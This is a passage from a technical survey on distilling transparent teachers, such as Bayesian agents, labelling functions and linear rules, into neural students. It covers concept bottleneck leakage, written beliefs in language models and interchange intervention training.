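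In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three flights and recommends one, then finds out which one the user prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, each scaled from 0 to 1. The user has a fixed preference of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each feature, where −1 means a strong preference for low values. A flight's value is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the matching preference, and the user always chooses the flight with the highest value. Leaving out the user with no preferences, there are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users.

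The teacher, which Qiu and colleagues call the Bayesian Assistant, starts by treating all 624 possible users as equally likely. After each choice, it rules out every user who would have chosen differently and divides the probability equally among the rest. It then averages the remaining users' preferences and recommends the flight with the highest value under that average.

As a smaller, invented example, suppose that only price and duration matter and that each preference is −1, 0 or 1. That leaves eight possible users. Flight A has a price of 0.2 and a duration of 0.7, while flight B has a price of 0.8 and a duration of 0.3. If the user picks A, four possible users remain: the three who want a low price, whatever they think of duration, and the one who ignores price and wants a long flight. Their average preference is −0.75 for price and +0.25 for duration, so the assistant will now favour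 cheap flights and, slightly, long ones.

Qiu and colleagues generated ten conversations for each of the 624 users and trained three small language models from 2024 to give the assistant's recommendations. The target in each round was a hard label, the recommended flight, without the assistant's probabilities. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models on the flight the user chose.

The table shows final-round accuracy, in percent, for Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, in that order. The models trained only on flights, so hotels and shopping test how well the skill transfers.

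| Task | Before training | Trained on true choices | Trained on the assistant's guesses | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37 / 38 / 37 | 61 / 62 / 53 | 76 / 75 / 68 | 81 (Bayesian Assistant) |
| Hotels | 37 / 41 / 36 | 53 / 56 / 48 | 66 / 65 / 59 | 81 (Bayesian Assistant) |
| Web shopping | 54 / 59 / 43 | 61 / 63 / 66 | 73 / 70 / 69 | 84 / 82 / 81 (trained on shopping) |

Before training, the models did little better on flights than the 33% expected from random guessing, and they hardly improved from the first round to the last. Training on the assistant's guesses brought their performance close to the assistant's, and they agreed with its recommendations about 80% of the time.

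The assistant's guesses make better targets than the true choices, even though many of them are wrong. This is probably because the true choice early in a conversation often depends on preferences the user hasn't yet revealed. To the student, such a target is partly noise, much like a hard label on an email with a 57% chance of being spam. The assistant's guess depends on what the conversation has revealed so far, so the student can learn to predict it.

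Qiu and colleagues used Gemma to test two other explanations for the gain. One was that any wrong answers help by keeping the model from fitting its training data too closely. But when they replaced 40% of the true choices with random wrong ones, final accuracy was only 45%. The other was that the assistant benefited from starting with the correct assumption that all users are equally likely. When they gave it each of two incorrect assumptions instead, the students still reached 71% and 66%. So the correct assumption helps but explains only a small part of the gain.

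Transfer to web shopping is the most useful result, because a Bayesian teacher would be hard to write for that task. The products are real, their descriptions are free text, and a user might want a machine-washable shirt in size XL. The student can apply what it learned from a teacher in a simple setting to one where the teacher can't run. But the advantage over training on true choices was smaller for shopping than for hotels, and was only three points for Qwen.

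The students also did better than their teacher with human users. In a test with 500 participants, people's choices matched their stated preferences only about 60% of the time. This is a serious problem for the Bayesian Assistant, because a single inconsistent choice can make it permanently rule out the user's true preferences. With simulated users, the Gemma student outperformed the assistant when between 10% and 60% of choices went against the user's preferences.

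This makes the students more useful, but it also shows that they don't strictly eliminate possible users as the assistant does. When the flights on offer are chosen to reveal as much as possible about the user, the assistant's accuracy becomes almost perfect, while the Gemma student's levels off. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the student only approximates the Bayesian procedure. Their accuracy tests can't show whether it holds anything like the assistant's beliefs. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) later found evidence that it does and that it partly uses them, in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*.

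### Hand-written rules as teachers

Data programming, the method behind the Snorkel software, builds a teacher from people's rules of thumb. To detect spam, for example, people write short programs called labelling functions instead of labelling emails one by one. Each function either labels an email or abstains. One might label an email "spam" if it mentions a prize. A label model then combines the functions' outputs into a probability that the email is spam.

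In its simplest form, the label model assumes that the functions make errors independently, which makes it close to Naive Bayes with votes as the attributes. A function that is right with probability a adds log(a/(1−a)) to the score when it votes "spam" and subtracts the same amount when it votes against. Suppose three functions are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, and half of all mail is spam. If the first and third vote "spam" and the second votes against, the odds of spam are 4 × 3/7 × 3/2 = 2.57, a probability of 0.72.

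Ordinary Naive Bayes gets its probabilities by counting labelled examples. The label model has no labelled examples to count, so it estimates each function's accuracy from how often the functions agree. In the example, the first two functions agree on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of emails. Three functions give three agreement rates, which is enough to work out all three accuracies if each function is right more often than not. Functions that look for similar words break the independence assumption, so the label model counts the same evidence twice, as Naive Bayes does with duplicate attributes.

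A deep network trains on the resulting probabilities but reads the emails themselves, so it can also judge emails on which every function abstains. Anyone can see which votes produced the target for a training email, but the network may judge a new email by words that none of the functions mention. The method is meant to produce training data with little effort, and it does nothing to make the network follow the votes.

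Rules can also correct a network while it trains. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016) tried this in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, with a network that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Their rule was that a sentence of the form "A but B", such as "slow, but beautifully acted", should have the same sentiment as B.

The teacher here is the student's own prediction, adjusted by the rule. If b is the student's probability that clause B is positive, Hu and colleagues' formula adds C(b − ½) to the log-odds that the whole sentence is positive, where C sets the strength of the rule. Suppose C is 6 and the student gives the whole sentence a 30% chance of being positive but gives B 90%. The rule adds 2.4 to the log-odds, and the teacher's answer becomes 83%. People can follow this adjustment, but not how the student made its two predictions. The student trains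 on both the true label and the adjusted prediction, with more weight on the adjusted prediction as training goes on.

Hu and colleagues reported that distilling the rule raised accuracy from 87.2% to 88.8%. When Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer repeated the experiment from 100 random starting points in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification* (2018), the average gain was only about 0.3 points. Chance could easily account for the original gain, because in a related setup the basic network's accuracy ranged from 83.5% to 87.2% depending on the starting point.

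The results on "A but B" sentences show how little of the rule the student learned. Applying the rule directly to the trained network's answers raised accuracy on these sentences from 80.3% to 89.6%, while distilling the rule into the network raised accuracy only to 82.2%. Krishna and colleagues also measured how far the network's predictions were from the rule-corrected versions. Distillation reduced this distance only from 0.27 to 0.26. A network that used ELMo, a set of word representations from a model trained on large amounts of text, had a distance of 0.13 without being taught the rule.

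The rule probably applied to too few phrases to have much influence on training. Only 3.5% of the 76,961 training phrases have the "A but B" form. On the others, the rule changes nothing, so the teacher's answer is the same as the student's.

### Passing corrections back to a black box

In *Intervening in Black Box*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025) distill in both directions. They first find classes that a trained image classifier often confuses, such as two kinds of flower. For these classes, they fit a transparent model to the classifier's scores. This model is a weighted sum of plain-language concepts, such as "oval petals". To measure how strongly each concept is present, they apply CLIP, a model that relates images to text, to the parts of the image that the classifier responds to.

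They then use labelled validation images to find concepts that push the transparent model away from the right class or towards a wrong one, and set those concepts' weights to zero. Finally, they train the original classifier to match the corrected model on the confused classes and to reproduce its own earlier predictions on the other classes.

Accuracy rose by about one point on average, and by 2.64 points in the best case. In six comparisons across three datasets, removing the concepts that the method selected raised accuracy by an average of 0.72 points, but removing random concepts also raised it by 0.30, so the correction explains only part of the gain. The rest may come from the extra training on validation images.

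The changes also spread beyond the classes the correction targeted. For three classifiers tested on flowers, 26% to 45% of the corrected errors didn't involve any of the confused classes. To show that the classifier's reasoning had changed, Xiong and colleagues give examples such as a sword lily that it had mistaken for a bougainvillea. After the correction, the influence of a visual feature at the centre of the flower fell from 0.11 to 0.05, and the classifier identified the flower correctly. But they chose their examples from images where the correction had worked, so these can't show how often a deleted concept loses its influence.

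### When answers are enough

The student learned much more from its teacher in the flight experiment than in the film-review experiment. Training on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses closed 89% of the gap between the original Gemma model and the assistant. On "A but B" sentences, distilling the rule gave only about a fifth of the improvement from applying it directly. The main reason may be that the flight data required the teacher's knowledge more often. Almost every round of a flight conversation required the student to use earlier choices, whereas the film-review rule affected few phrases. A student could similarly fail to learn a teacher's most important attribute if it rarely comes up in the training data, even if the student matches the teacher's answers well on average.

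Answer-only training can carry over much of a linear model's ranking of patients, and a way of responding to evidence that still works on new tasks. The evidence that it carries over attributes is weaker, since the matches in the clinical network were loose and many features had no match. It has not been shown to make a student combine those attributes as its teacher does. The Gemma student's tolerance of inconsistent users suggests that a student can learn most of its teacher's answers while computing them differently.

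## Training the student on attributes as well as answers

A student trained only on answers may or may not represent the teacher's attributes. If people have labelled the attributes in the training data, the student can learn from those labels too. It can predict the attributes alongside its answer, compute its answer from the attributes it predicts, or write the attributes out as text before it answers.

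Using predicted attributes to reach an answer predates modern deep networks. In 2009, Lampert and colleagues used attributes to identify kinds of animal that were missing from their system's training pictures, a task called zero-shot recognition. The system estimated the probability of each attribute separately and combined the estimates with a product rule. If it gives a photo a 90% chance of showing stripes, 80% of showing hooves and 10% of showing spots, then in the simplest version of the rule a zebra, which has stripes and hooves but no spots, scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.65. A leopard, which has spots but no stripes or hooves, scores 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, as in Naive Bayes, which shows how much each attribute contributed. According to *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), neural networks that go straight from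 pixels to an answer soon became more accurate than such systems.

### Side heads

The easiest way to add attributes to a deep network is to give it extra outputs, or side heads. The network turns an email into an internal state, from which one head predicts the answer and the others predict the attributes. The loss is

L = L_answer(ŷ, y) + λ Σⱼ L_attribute(ĉⱼ, cⱼ),

where y is the teacher's answer, cⱼ is the label for attribute j, hats mark the student's predictions, and λ sets how much the attributes count.

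The attribute term rewards the network for keeping the attributes in its internal state, but nothing in the loss rewards the answer head for using them. Side heads therefore guarantee only that people can read the attributes from the student, with whatever accuracy the heads have on new emails. Koh and colleagues point out that changing a side head's prediction doesn't change the answer, because the answer isn't computed from that prediction. To make the answer depend on the attributes, training has to constrain the internal state itself, as interchange training does.

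Side heads can still improve accuracy. Koh and colleagues trained networks on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with labels for 112 attributes such as wing colour. A network with a side head trained to predict the attributes misidentified 16.2% of the birds in the test set, compared with 17.5% for a network without one.

### Concept bottlenecks

In a concept bottleneck, one part of the network, g, turns the input into attribute scores, and another part, f, computes the answer from those scores alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training it:

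- **Independent:** g learns to predict the labelled attributes, and f separately learns to predict the answer from the labelled attributes.
- **Sequential:** g learns in the same way, then f learns to predict the answer from g's scores.
- **Joint:** g and f train together on L_answer(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_attribute(gⱼ(x), cⱼ).

A transparent teacher already computes answers from attributes, so its formula can serve as f without independent training. The formula has the same weakness as an independently trained f, because both are designed for correct attributes but receive noisy predictions. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes this weakness of independent training as a mismatch between training and use. Sequential training avoids the mismatch by training f on the scores it will later receive.

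Koh and colleagues tested the three methods on the birds and on 36,369 knee x-rays. The x-ray task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten clinical attributes, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. They measured error on this task as root mean square error, which is roughly the typical distance from the correct grade.

| Network | X-ray error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
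| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| No attribute training | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Side heads | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottlenecks did not reduce accuracy on x-rays, but they did on birds. They also identified the bird attributes more accurately, getting between 3.1% and 3.4% wrong, compared with 9.3% for a linear probe on the network without attribute training.

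A bottleneck also lets people correct an attribute and see how the answer changes. On the x-rays, replacing two predicted attributes with their true values reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint bottleneck with a small λ of 0.01, replacing the attributes with their true values made the answers slightly worse. Corrections also helped less when f was a single weighted sum than when it was a small neural network, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to use a linear teacher as f. Koh and colleagues couldn't explain this difference.

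In another test, Koh and colleagues gave each bird species its own type of background during training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, compared with between 48% and 50% for the bottlenecks. Several species share each attribute, so each attribute appears against many backgrounds in training, which makes the background a less useful clue to the attribute.

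A bottleneck that predicts attributes accurately may still not reason as its teacher does. To remove labelling errors, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes, chosen by majority vote. A network could therefore recognise the species first and then fill in its attributes. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for the pixels that influenced each attribute score. They found that the score for "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, in both joint and independent bottlenecks. They caution that the methods for finding these pixels may not suit such networks.

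### How one score can carry two attributes

A bottleneck can also fail because an attribute score can take many values, while the attribute itself has only two. The student can use the extra values to pass on other information about the answer, which researchers call leakage.

Suppose every email in a mailbox comes from an unknown sender, and half contain a link and half mention money, independently of each other. The teacher is the invented spam filter with three attributes, but people have labelled only the links, so the student's bottleneck is a single score, its probability that the email contains a link.

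| Email | Teacher's answer | Clean link score | Best answer from it | Leaky link score | Answer from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.077 | 0 | 0.303 | 0.05 | 0.077 |
| Money only | 0.529 | 0 | 0.303 | 0.25 | 0.529 |
| Link only | 0.571 | 1 | 0.759 | 0.75 | 0.571 |
| Both | 0.947 | 1 | 0.759 | 0.95 | 0.947 |

A student with clean scores has no information about whether an email mentions money, so its best answer is an average over both cases. The leaky student matches the teacher on every email, and it also gets every link right if scores above 0.5 count as "link". But its link score no longer has its stated meaning. A person would read 0.75 as some doubt about the link, when it means "a link and no mention of money". *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) makes the general point that people can't read a leaky score as the probability that the attribute is present.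 Correcting the score can also make the answer wrong. If someone sees that the email does contain a link and changes 0.75 to 1, the answer rises from 0.571 to about 0.95, as though the email also mentioned money.

Joint training rewards this leakage. With the usual cross-entropy losses, the leaky scores reduce the answer loss by 0.12 per email and add 0.17 to the attribute loss, so leaking lowers the total loss if λ is below about 0.7. Leaking could still lower the total loss at a larger λ if the student used scores of 0.99 and 0.999 for emails with a link, and 0.01 and 0.001 for those without. These scores add only 0.006 to the attribute loss, so they would lower the total loss until λ exceeded 20, provided that f could distinguish such similar scores.

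### The first experiments on leakage

Margeloiu and colleagues looked for leakage by training x-ray bottlenecks with only one attribute each. They compared these with a model that received the attribute's true value. The table shows the average error across the ten attributes and the error with all ten together.

| Source of the attributes | One attribute | All ten |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.69 | 0.16 |
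| Independent bottleneck | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.47 | 0.42 |

A jointly trained bottleneck with one attribute did almost as well as one with all ten, and much better than would be possible using only the true value of that attribute. The predicted score for that attribute must therefore have carried other information about the x-ray. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only method that makes bottlenecks work as intended.

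Sequential bottlenecks also did slightly better than the true value for nine of the ten attributes. Margeloiu and colleagues treat the two as similar, but the small advantage fits what Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using only the attributes "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all 4s and 5s from the data, so the correct attribute values were always "no" and couldn't help with the task. They trained g on the attributes alone, then trained f to predict odd or even from g's scores. f was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

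The scores leaked information about the answer even though g had never trained on it. Even among digits that aren't 4s, a network's "is a 4" score varies with how much the digit looks like a 4, so it carries information about the digit's shape. Here the score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone was enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time.

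Mahinpei and colleagues also tested what happens when an attribute is missing. They generated data with three independent yes/no attributes, where the answer was "yes" if at least two were present. With only two of the attributes, the answer is certain when they agree and a coin flip when they don't, so the AUC can't exceed 0.875. A joint bottleneck with labels for those two attributes reached 0.999. Adding an unlabelled third score to hold the missing attribute didn't reliably help, because the network often used it for something else. Removing the correlations between scores didn't solve the problem either, since uncorrelated scores can still depend on each other in more complicated ways. Leakage also made one attribute appear more important than it was.

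### Measuring leakage

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, by Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), measures leakage as extra information. Task leakage is the information an attribute score carries about the answer beyond what the true attribute carries. In the email example, suppose the answer is "spam" whenever the teacher's probability is above 0.5. Every email with a link or a mention of money is then spam. Knowing whether an email has a link provides 0.31 bits of information about this answer, while the leaky score provides all 0.81 bits, so the task leakage is 0.5 bits. Scores can also leak information about other attributes. In this mailbox, knowing whether an email has a link provides no information about whether it mentions money, but the leaky score provides the full 1 bit.

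When Parisini and colleagues trained on the same "one or the other" rule and gave the attributes little weight, the scores for one attribute followed the answer more closely than they followed the attribute itself. Across models and datasets, their leakage measures were good predictors of how well a bottleneck responds to corrections.

But low leakage doesn't prove that the answer depends on the attributes. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports task leakage of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck and 0.002 for a more elaborate design, which scored lower because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its attributes. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by scrambling the attributes so that they lose their meaning. Any accuracy above chance is then leakage. By this test, a bottleneck that takes its attributes from an image-and-text model instead of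 human labels leaked strongly.

### Reducing leakage

The simplest remedy for leakage is to round every attribute score to 0 or 1 before f receives it. Parisini and colleagues say that this makes leakage impossible by definition if the bottleneck is also trained independently. Mahinpei and colleagues are less sure, because even meaningless yes/no attributes can carry a lot of information about the input if there are enough of them. The risk is lower when the teacher has few attributes.

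Rounding can reduce accuracy. In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) rounded the attributes and replaced f with a few small decision trees. Accuracy fell from 79.8% to 75.9% on birds, but only from 89.6% to 88.8% on news articles. Some of the loss may come from the trees rather than the rounding.

Other methods keep the scores continuous and add a penalty to the loss. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) requires the score to be predictable from the true attribute. In the email example, knowing that there is a link isn't enough to predict whether the score is 0.75 or 0.95, so the loss would penalise the difference. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises task leakage directly. This halved the error in the attributes but only reduced the leakage from 0.208 to 0.145. *Concepts'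 Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises information about the input while preserving information about the answer. It reports much less leakage, but the leaked mention of money is information about the answer, so there is no obvious reason why this penalty would remove it.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that bottlenecks should leak, because lists of attributes are nearly always incomplete. A bottleneck that can't recognise scales, for example, will struggle to identify reptiles unless that information gets through some other way. He calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and responds well to corrections, and recommends training the model to answer correctly when all its attributes have their true values.

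In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) reply that people usually correct only a few attributes. They prove that a correction can make the answers arbitrarily worse even when Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for benign leakage hold almost exactly. In their experiments, training for full correction didn't reliably prevent harm from partial correction. Adding a penalty for every correction that increased the loss made such harm much rarer and smaller, without reducing accuracy.

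The argument that leakage is benign is weaker when the student imitates a transparent teacher. The teacher computes its answers from its attributes, so a complete set of attribute labels already contains all the information needed to reproduce those answers. Leakage can help the student only if some attributes lack labels, if the student can't recognise them well from its input, or if it later trains on true outcomes that the teacher gets wrong. In that last case, the leaked information may be what makes the student more accurate than its teacher.

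### Two linear steps make one

Some bottlenecks don't constrain the answer. Many recent ones begin with a pretrained network that turns an image into a list of numbers, h. They compute the attribute scores as weighted sums of those numbers, W₁h, and the answer as weighted sums of the scores, W₂(W₁h). The product W₂W₁ is a single table of weights, W, so the whole calculation is Wh, an ordinary linear classifier.

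Suppose that h has two numbers and the scores are a₁ = h₁ + h₂ and a₂ = h₁ − h₂. A classifier that uses 3h₁ + h₂ can use 2a₁ + a₂ instead, which is the same quantity. Any other weighted sum of h₁ and h₂ can also be written in terms of a₁ and a₂, because together they determine both numbers. This is true whether a₁ is supposed to mean "striped wing" or nothing at all. In general, if there are as many independent scores as numbers in h, W₂ can be chosen to reproduce any linear classifier on h. With fewer scores, W₂ can reproduce only the classifiers whose weights are combinations of the rows of W₁.

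In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) showed the problem by replacing sensible attributes with 2,500 random strings of letters. The linear bottleneck was still more than 85% accurate on a set of 100 image classes, and it did equally well with terms from Roman law. Nobody would trust an explanation based on such attributes, but if the attributes were sensible, the same accuracy might seem to confirm the explanation.

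To address this, they add a non-linear step to the calculation of the attribute scores. Accuracy was then 85.5% with relevant attributes and about 25 points lower, at about 60%, with irrelevant ones. The step therefore makes the choice of attributes matter, but it doesn't stop leakage, since guessing would give 1%.

Tapli and colleagues also used distillation in the usual direction, with a classifier that bypasses the attributes as the teacher and the bottleneck as the student. This raised the student's accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5%, compared with 91.3% for the teacher. They say that further work should check these students for leakage. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) use a black-box teacher to choose a small set of attributes. Each round adds the attribute that best explains where the bottleneck's predictions still differ from the teacher's.

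The joint bottleneck that Koh and colleagues trained on birds also had two linear steps in a row, because f was a weighted sum of raw scores rather than probabilities. Converting the scores to probabilities first raised the error from 19.9% to 22.4% but made corrections more effective. A student that uses a linear teacher's formula as f should convert its scores too. Keeping the teacher's weights fixed also helps, because the student then can't choose a W₂ that undoes the attributes, though its scores can still leak information.

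### Writing beliefs before acting

Language models can write their attributes down. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) tested whether doing so helps a student learn from a Bayesian agent. Their student has to choose which questions to ask as well as make recommendations, whereas the student in the flight experiment by Qiu and colleagues only had to make recommendations.

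After each answer, the teacher approximately updates its belief (its probabilities for the unknowns) by choosing, from distributions of a convenient form, the one closest to the exact Bayesian result. It then selects the question whose answer should be most informative on average. Among yes/no questions with definite answers, this is the one whose probability of "yes" is closest to 50%.

Li and colleagues used three tasks:

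- **Circuits:** three hidden logic circuits each turn three yes/no inputs into one output. Together they have 24 possible outputs. The student may ask for 18 of them, then has to give all 24.
- **Films:** a simulated user has hidden weights for eight film attributes. The student asks the user to compare ten pairs of films, then recommends one of 40 others. It succeeds only if it picks the user's favourite.
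- **Words:** the student has to find a secret five-letter word from a list of 40. After each guess it learns which letters are right and which are in the wrong place.

The student was Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024. One version trained only on the teacher's actions (its questions and final answers). A second trained to write the teacher's belief before each action. For circuits, the belief was the probability that each of the 24 outputs is 1. For films, it was the estimated weights and, before the recommendation, a score for every film. For words, it was the feedback on the last guess, a check of each remaining word against that feedback, and a list of the words that passed.

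The table shows the share of circuit and film tasks solved and the average number of guesses per word, counting an unsolved word as 40 guesses.

| Task | Before training | Actions only | Beliefs and actions | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits solved | 0.000 | 0.920 | 0.927 | 1.000 |
| Favourite film found | 0.032 | 0.085 | 0.345 | 0.410 |
| Guesses per word | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Writing the belief made a large difference for films and words, where the student has to work out the solution from what it has learned, but almost none for circuits, where the answers to the questions are most of the solution.

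To find out what the film student lacked, Li and colleagues tested its questions and recommendations separately. The actions-only student succeeded 8.5% of the time, and did no better when it received the teacher's questions and answers and had only to recommend a film. But when a near-exact Bayesian calculation made the recommendation from the student's own questions and answers, success rose to 30.5%. The student had gathered much of the information it needed but couldn't turn it into a recommendation. Similarly, in 150 of the 155 word games that the actions-only student failed, its guesses had already ruled out every word but the right one.

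The form of the written belief affected how well the student played. In an earlier version of the word task, the student listed the surviving words without spelling them out. It averaged 31.9 guesses over 100 test games, no better than before training. Language models process text in chunks that often span several letters, so the student probably had no access to the individual letters in the words. When it spelled out the words and checked them one at a time, the average fell to 3.1 guesses.

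These results don't show that the beliefs themselves made the difference, because writing them also gives the student more text to learn from and more steps in which to calculate. The circuit data had about 0.8 million training tokens (chunks of text) with actions only and 8.9 million with beliefs. Equally long text without the beliefs would be a useful comparison. Each version also trained only once. Two actions-only word students with identical training data differed by 3.8 guesses, far less than the 15.8 guesses that writing the belief saved.

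### Better teachers and new tasks

Li and colleagues also tried a teacher that computes its beliefs exactly. On circuits, both teachers solved every task, but when the students were trained on actions only, the exact teacher's student solved 64.3% of the tasks, compared with 92.0% for the approximate teacher's student. Training the students to write the beliefs as well narrowed the gap to 84.0% against 92.7%.

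Most failures by the exact teacher's students came after they had asked enough questions to identify the circuits, so they went wrong in working out the final answer. Li and colleagues suggest, but don't claim to have shown, that the exact teacher's choices between equally good questions were harder to predict, which would fit the higher validation loss of its actions-only student. On films, the more accurate teacher did produce a better student, with 40.9% success against 34.5%. With only one training run for each, the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but a teacher's accuracy is clearly not enough to predict how well its student will do.

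When Li and colleagues trained a student on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, it did about as badly as a model without the training. It solved none of the circuits, found the favourite film 2.8% of the time and needed 30.0 guesses per word. Its questions about circuits identified them in only 4.7% of cases, down from 45.7% before training. The students that Qiu and colleagues trained on flights could apply their training to hotels and shopping, but those tasks were much more alike. Writing out a belief evidently doesn't teach a student to reason like a Bayesian agent in general.

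### Does the student use what it writes?

The students' actions almost always agreed with their written beliefs. The film student recommended the film with the highest written score 97.6% of the time, and the circuit student's final answer matched its written probabilities 97% of the time. This is encouraging, but agreement could arise without the student using the belief. Its loss for each turn is

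−log p(belief | conversation) − log p(action | conversation, belief).

The action can depend on the belief and also directly on the conversation. A student that computed the belief and the action separately, and got both right, would show perfect agreement.

Mistakes are more informative than correct answers. The film student was wrong roughly two-thirds of the time, but its answers still agreed with its written scores, so two separate correct calculations can't explain the agreement. The circuit student failed 20 times after its questions had identified the circuits. In 15 of these cases the written belief already contained the mistake, and in 12 of those the final answer copied it. The student of the exact teacher copied the mistake from its belief into its final answer in all 40 such cases.

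Even when the same mistake appears in both the belief and the answer, the student might have made it internally and then expressed it twice. The word task provides better evidence against this. Sometimes the student's check correctly kept the secret word, but the student left it out when copying the remaining words into its list. The students of the approximate and exact teachers dropped the secret word from their lists in 15 test games in total, through either these copying errors or wrong checks, and solved only three of those games. All the feedback was still in the conversation, so a student that ignored its list could have recovered. However, these cases are few, and the teacher's examples never showed how to recover from an incorrect list.

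An experimenter could test directly whether the student uses its written belief by changing the belief and leaving the conversation alone. If the student has written 0.95 for one output of a circuit, the experimenter could change it to 0.05 and see whether the final answer changes too. Li and colleagues' checks compare beliefs and actions that the student wrote itself, so they establish that the two agree and make it plausible that the student uses its beliefs to choose its actions. Hiding the conversation from the student when it gives its final answer would be a stricter test, because the conversation could then affect the answer only through the written belief. The belief could still carry other information, since a probability with two decimal places has room for more than one meaning.

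## Training the student's internal states to follow the teacher

An attribute inside a network is a pattern of activations, which an experimenter can edit much as they can edit a written belief. Training can include such edits and penalise the student whenever its answer doesn't change as the teacher's would. This pushes the student to compute its answer from that pattern.

Training a student only on the teacher's outputs does not require it to compute them the same way. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compared GPT-2 and other language models with students distilled from them. The students reorganised, compressed or dropped parts of the teacher's mechanism, and often relied more heavily on a few components.

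### Swapping states between two inputs

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned the edit into a training method, interchange intervention training. With the three-attribute spam filter as the teacher, it would work like this:

1. Write the teacher as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. The filter has a variable for the link, one for the sender and one for money, and a rule that turns them into a probability of spam.
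2. Assign each variable a place in the student. For example, 16 numbers in a middle layer could belong to the link, the next 16 to the sender and the next 16 to money.
3. Pick two emails, a base and a source. Suppose the base has a link and an unknown sender but doesn't mention money, while the source mentions money and has neither of the other attributes.
4. Run the student on the source and save its 16 numbers for money. Then run it on the base, but overwrite the base's money numbers with the saved ones.
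5. Make the same swap in the teacher. The base now counts as mentioning money, so the teacher's answer rises from 0.571 to 0.947. Train the student to give 0.947 as well.

Swapping the link or the sender instead gives two more targets. All three are the filter's outputs under hypothetical changes, and nobody has to rewrite an email to use them. When the student misses a target, training backpropagates the error through both runs, changing how the student processes the source email and how it uses the result.

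Swaps that leave the teacher's output unchanged are also useful, because they penalise leakage. The leaky student described earlier gave a link score of 0.75 to emails with only a link and 0.95 to emails that also mentioned money. If the link score from an email with both is swapped into an email with only a link, the teacher's output stays at 0.571, since both emails have a link. The student's output rises to 0.947, and the loss penalises the difference.

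For one variable V, the loss is

L = Σ Loss(C(b, s, V), N(b, s, Π(V))),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of a base b and a source s. C(b, s, V) is the teacher's answer to b when V takes its value from s. Π(V) is the place assigned to V, and N(b, s, Π(V)) is the student's answer after the matching swap. A teacher with several variables needs one such loss for each.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which student and teacher give the same output. At 100%, the teacher is a causal abstraction of the student, meaning it correctly predicts the effect of every swap. A loss of zero guarantees this if each term in the sum is zero only when the two outputs agree, because no term can be negative and so a sum of zero means every term is zero. Cross-entropy doesn't reach zero when the target is a probability such as 0.947, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence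 does, and *CAuSE* (2025) uses it for interchange training.

The guarantee covers only the inputs in the sum, and only swaps of one variable at a time. In practice, researchers sample pairs and the loss stays above zero, so they report the accuracy. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines this accuracy as an average over a chosen distribution of swaps, so a score of 95% is hard to interpret without knowing which swaps were included.

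### An AND network that fails six swaps

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that should answer "true" only if both its inputs are true. The teacher has one variable for each input and checks whether both are true. The student has one unit for each variable and answers "true" if the two units add up to more than 1.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
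| Both true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 | True |
| Only the first true | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | False |
| Only the second true | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | False |
| Neither true | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |

All four answers are right, but each unit also picks up 0.05 from the other unit's input. The student depends on these extras, because 0.45 and 0.50 fall short of 1 without them.

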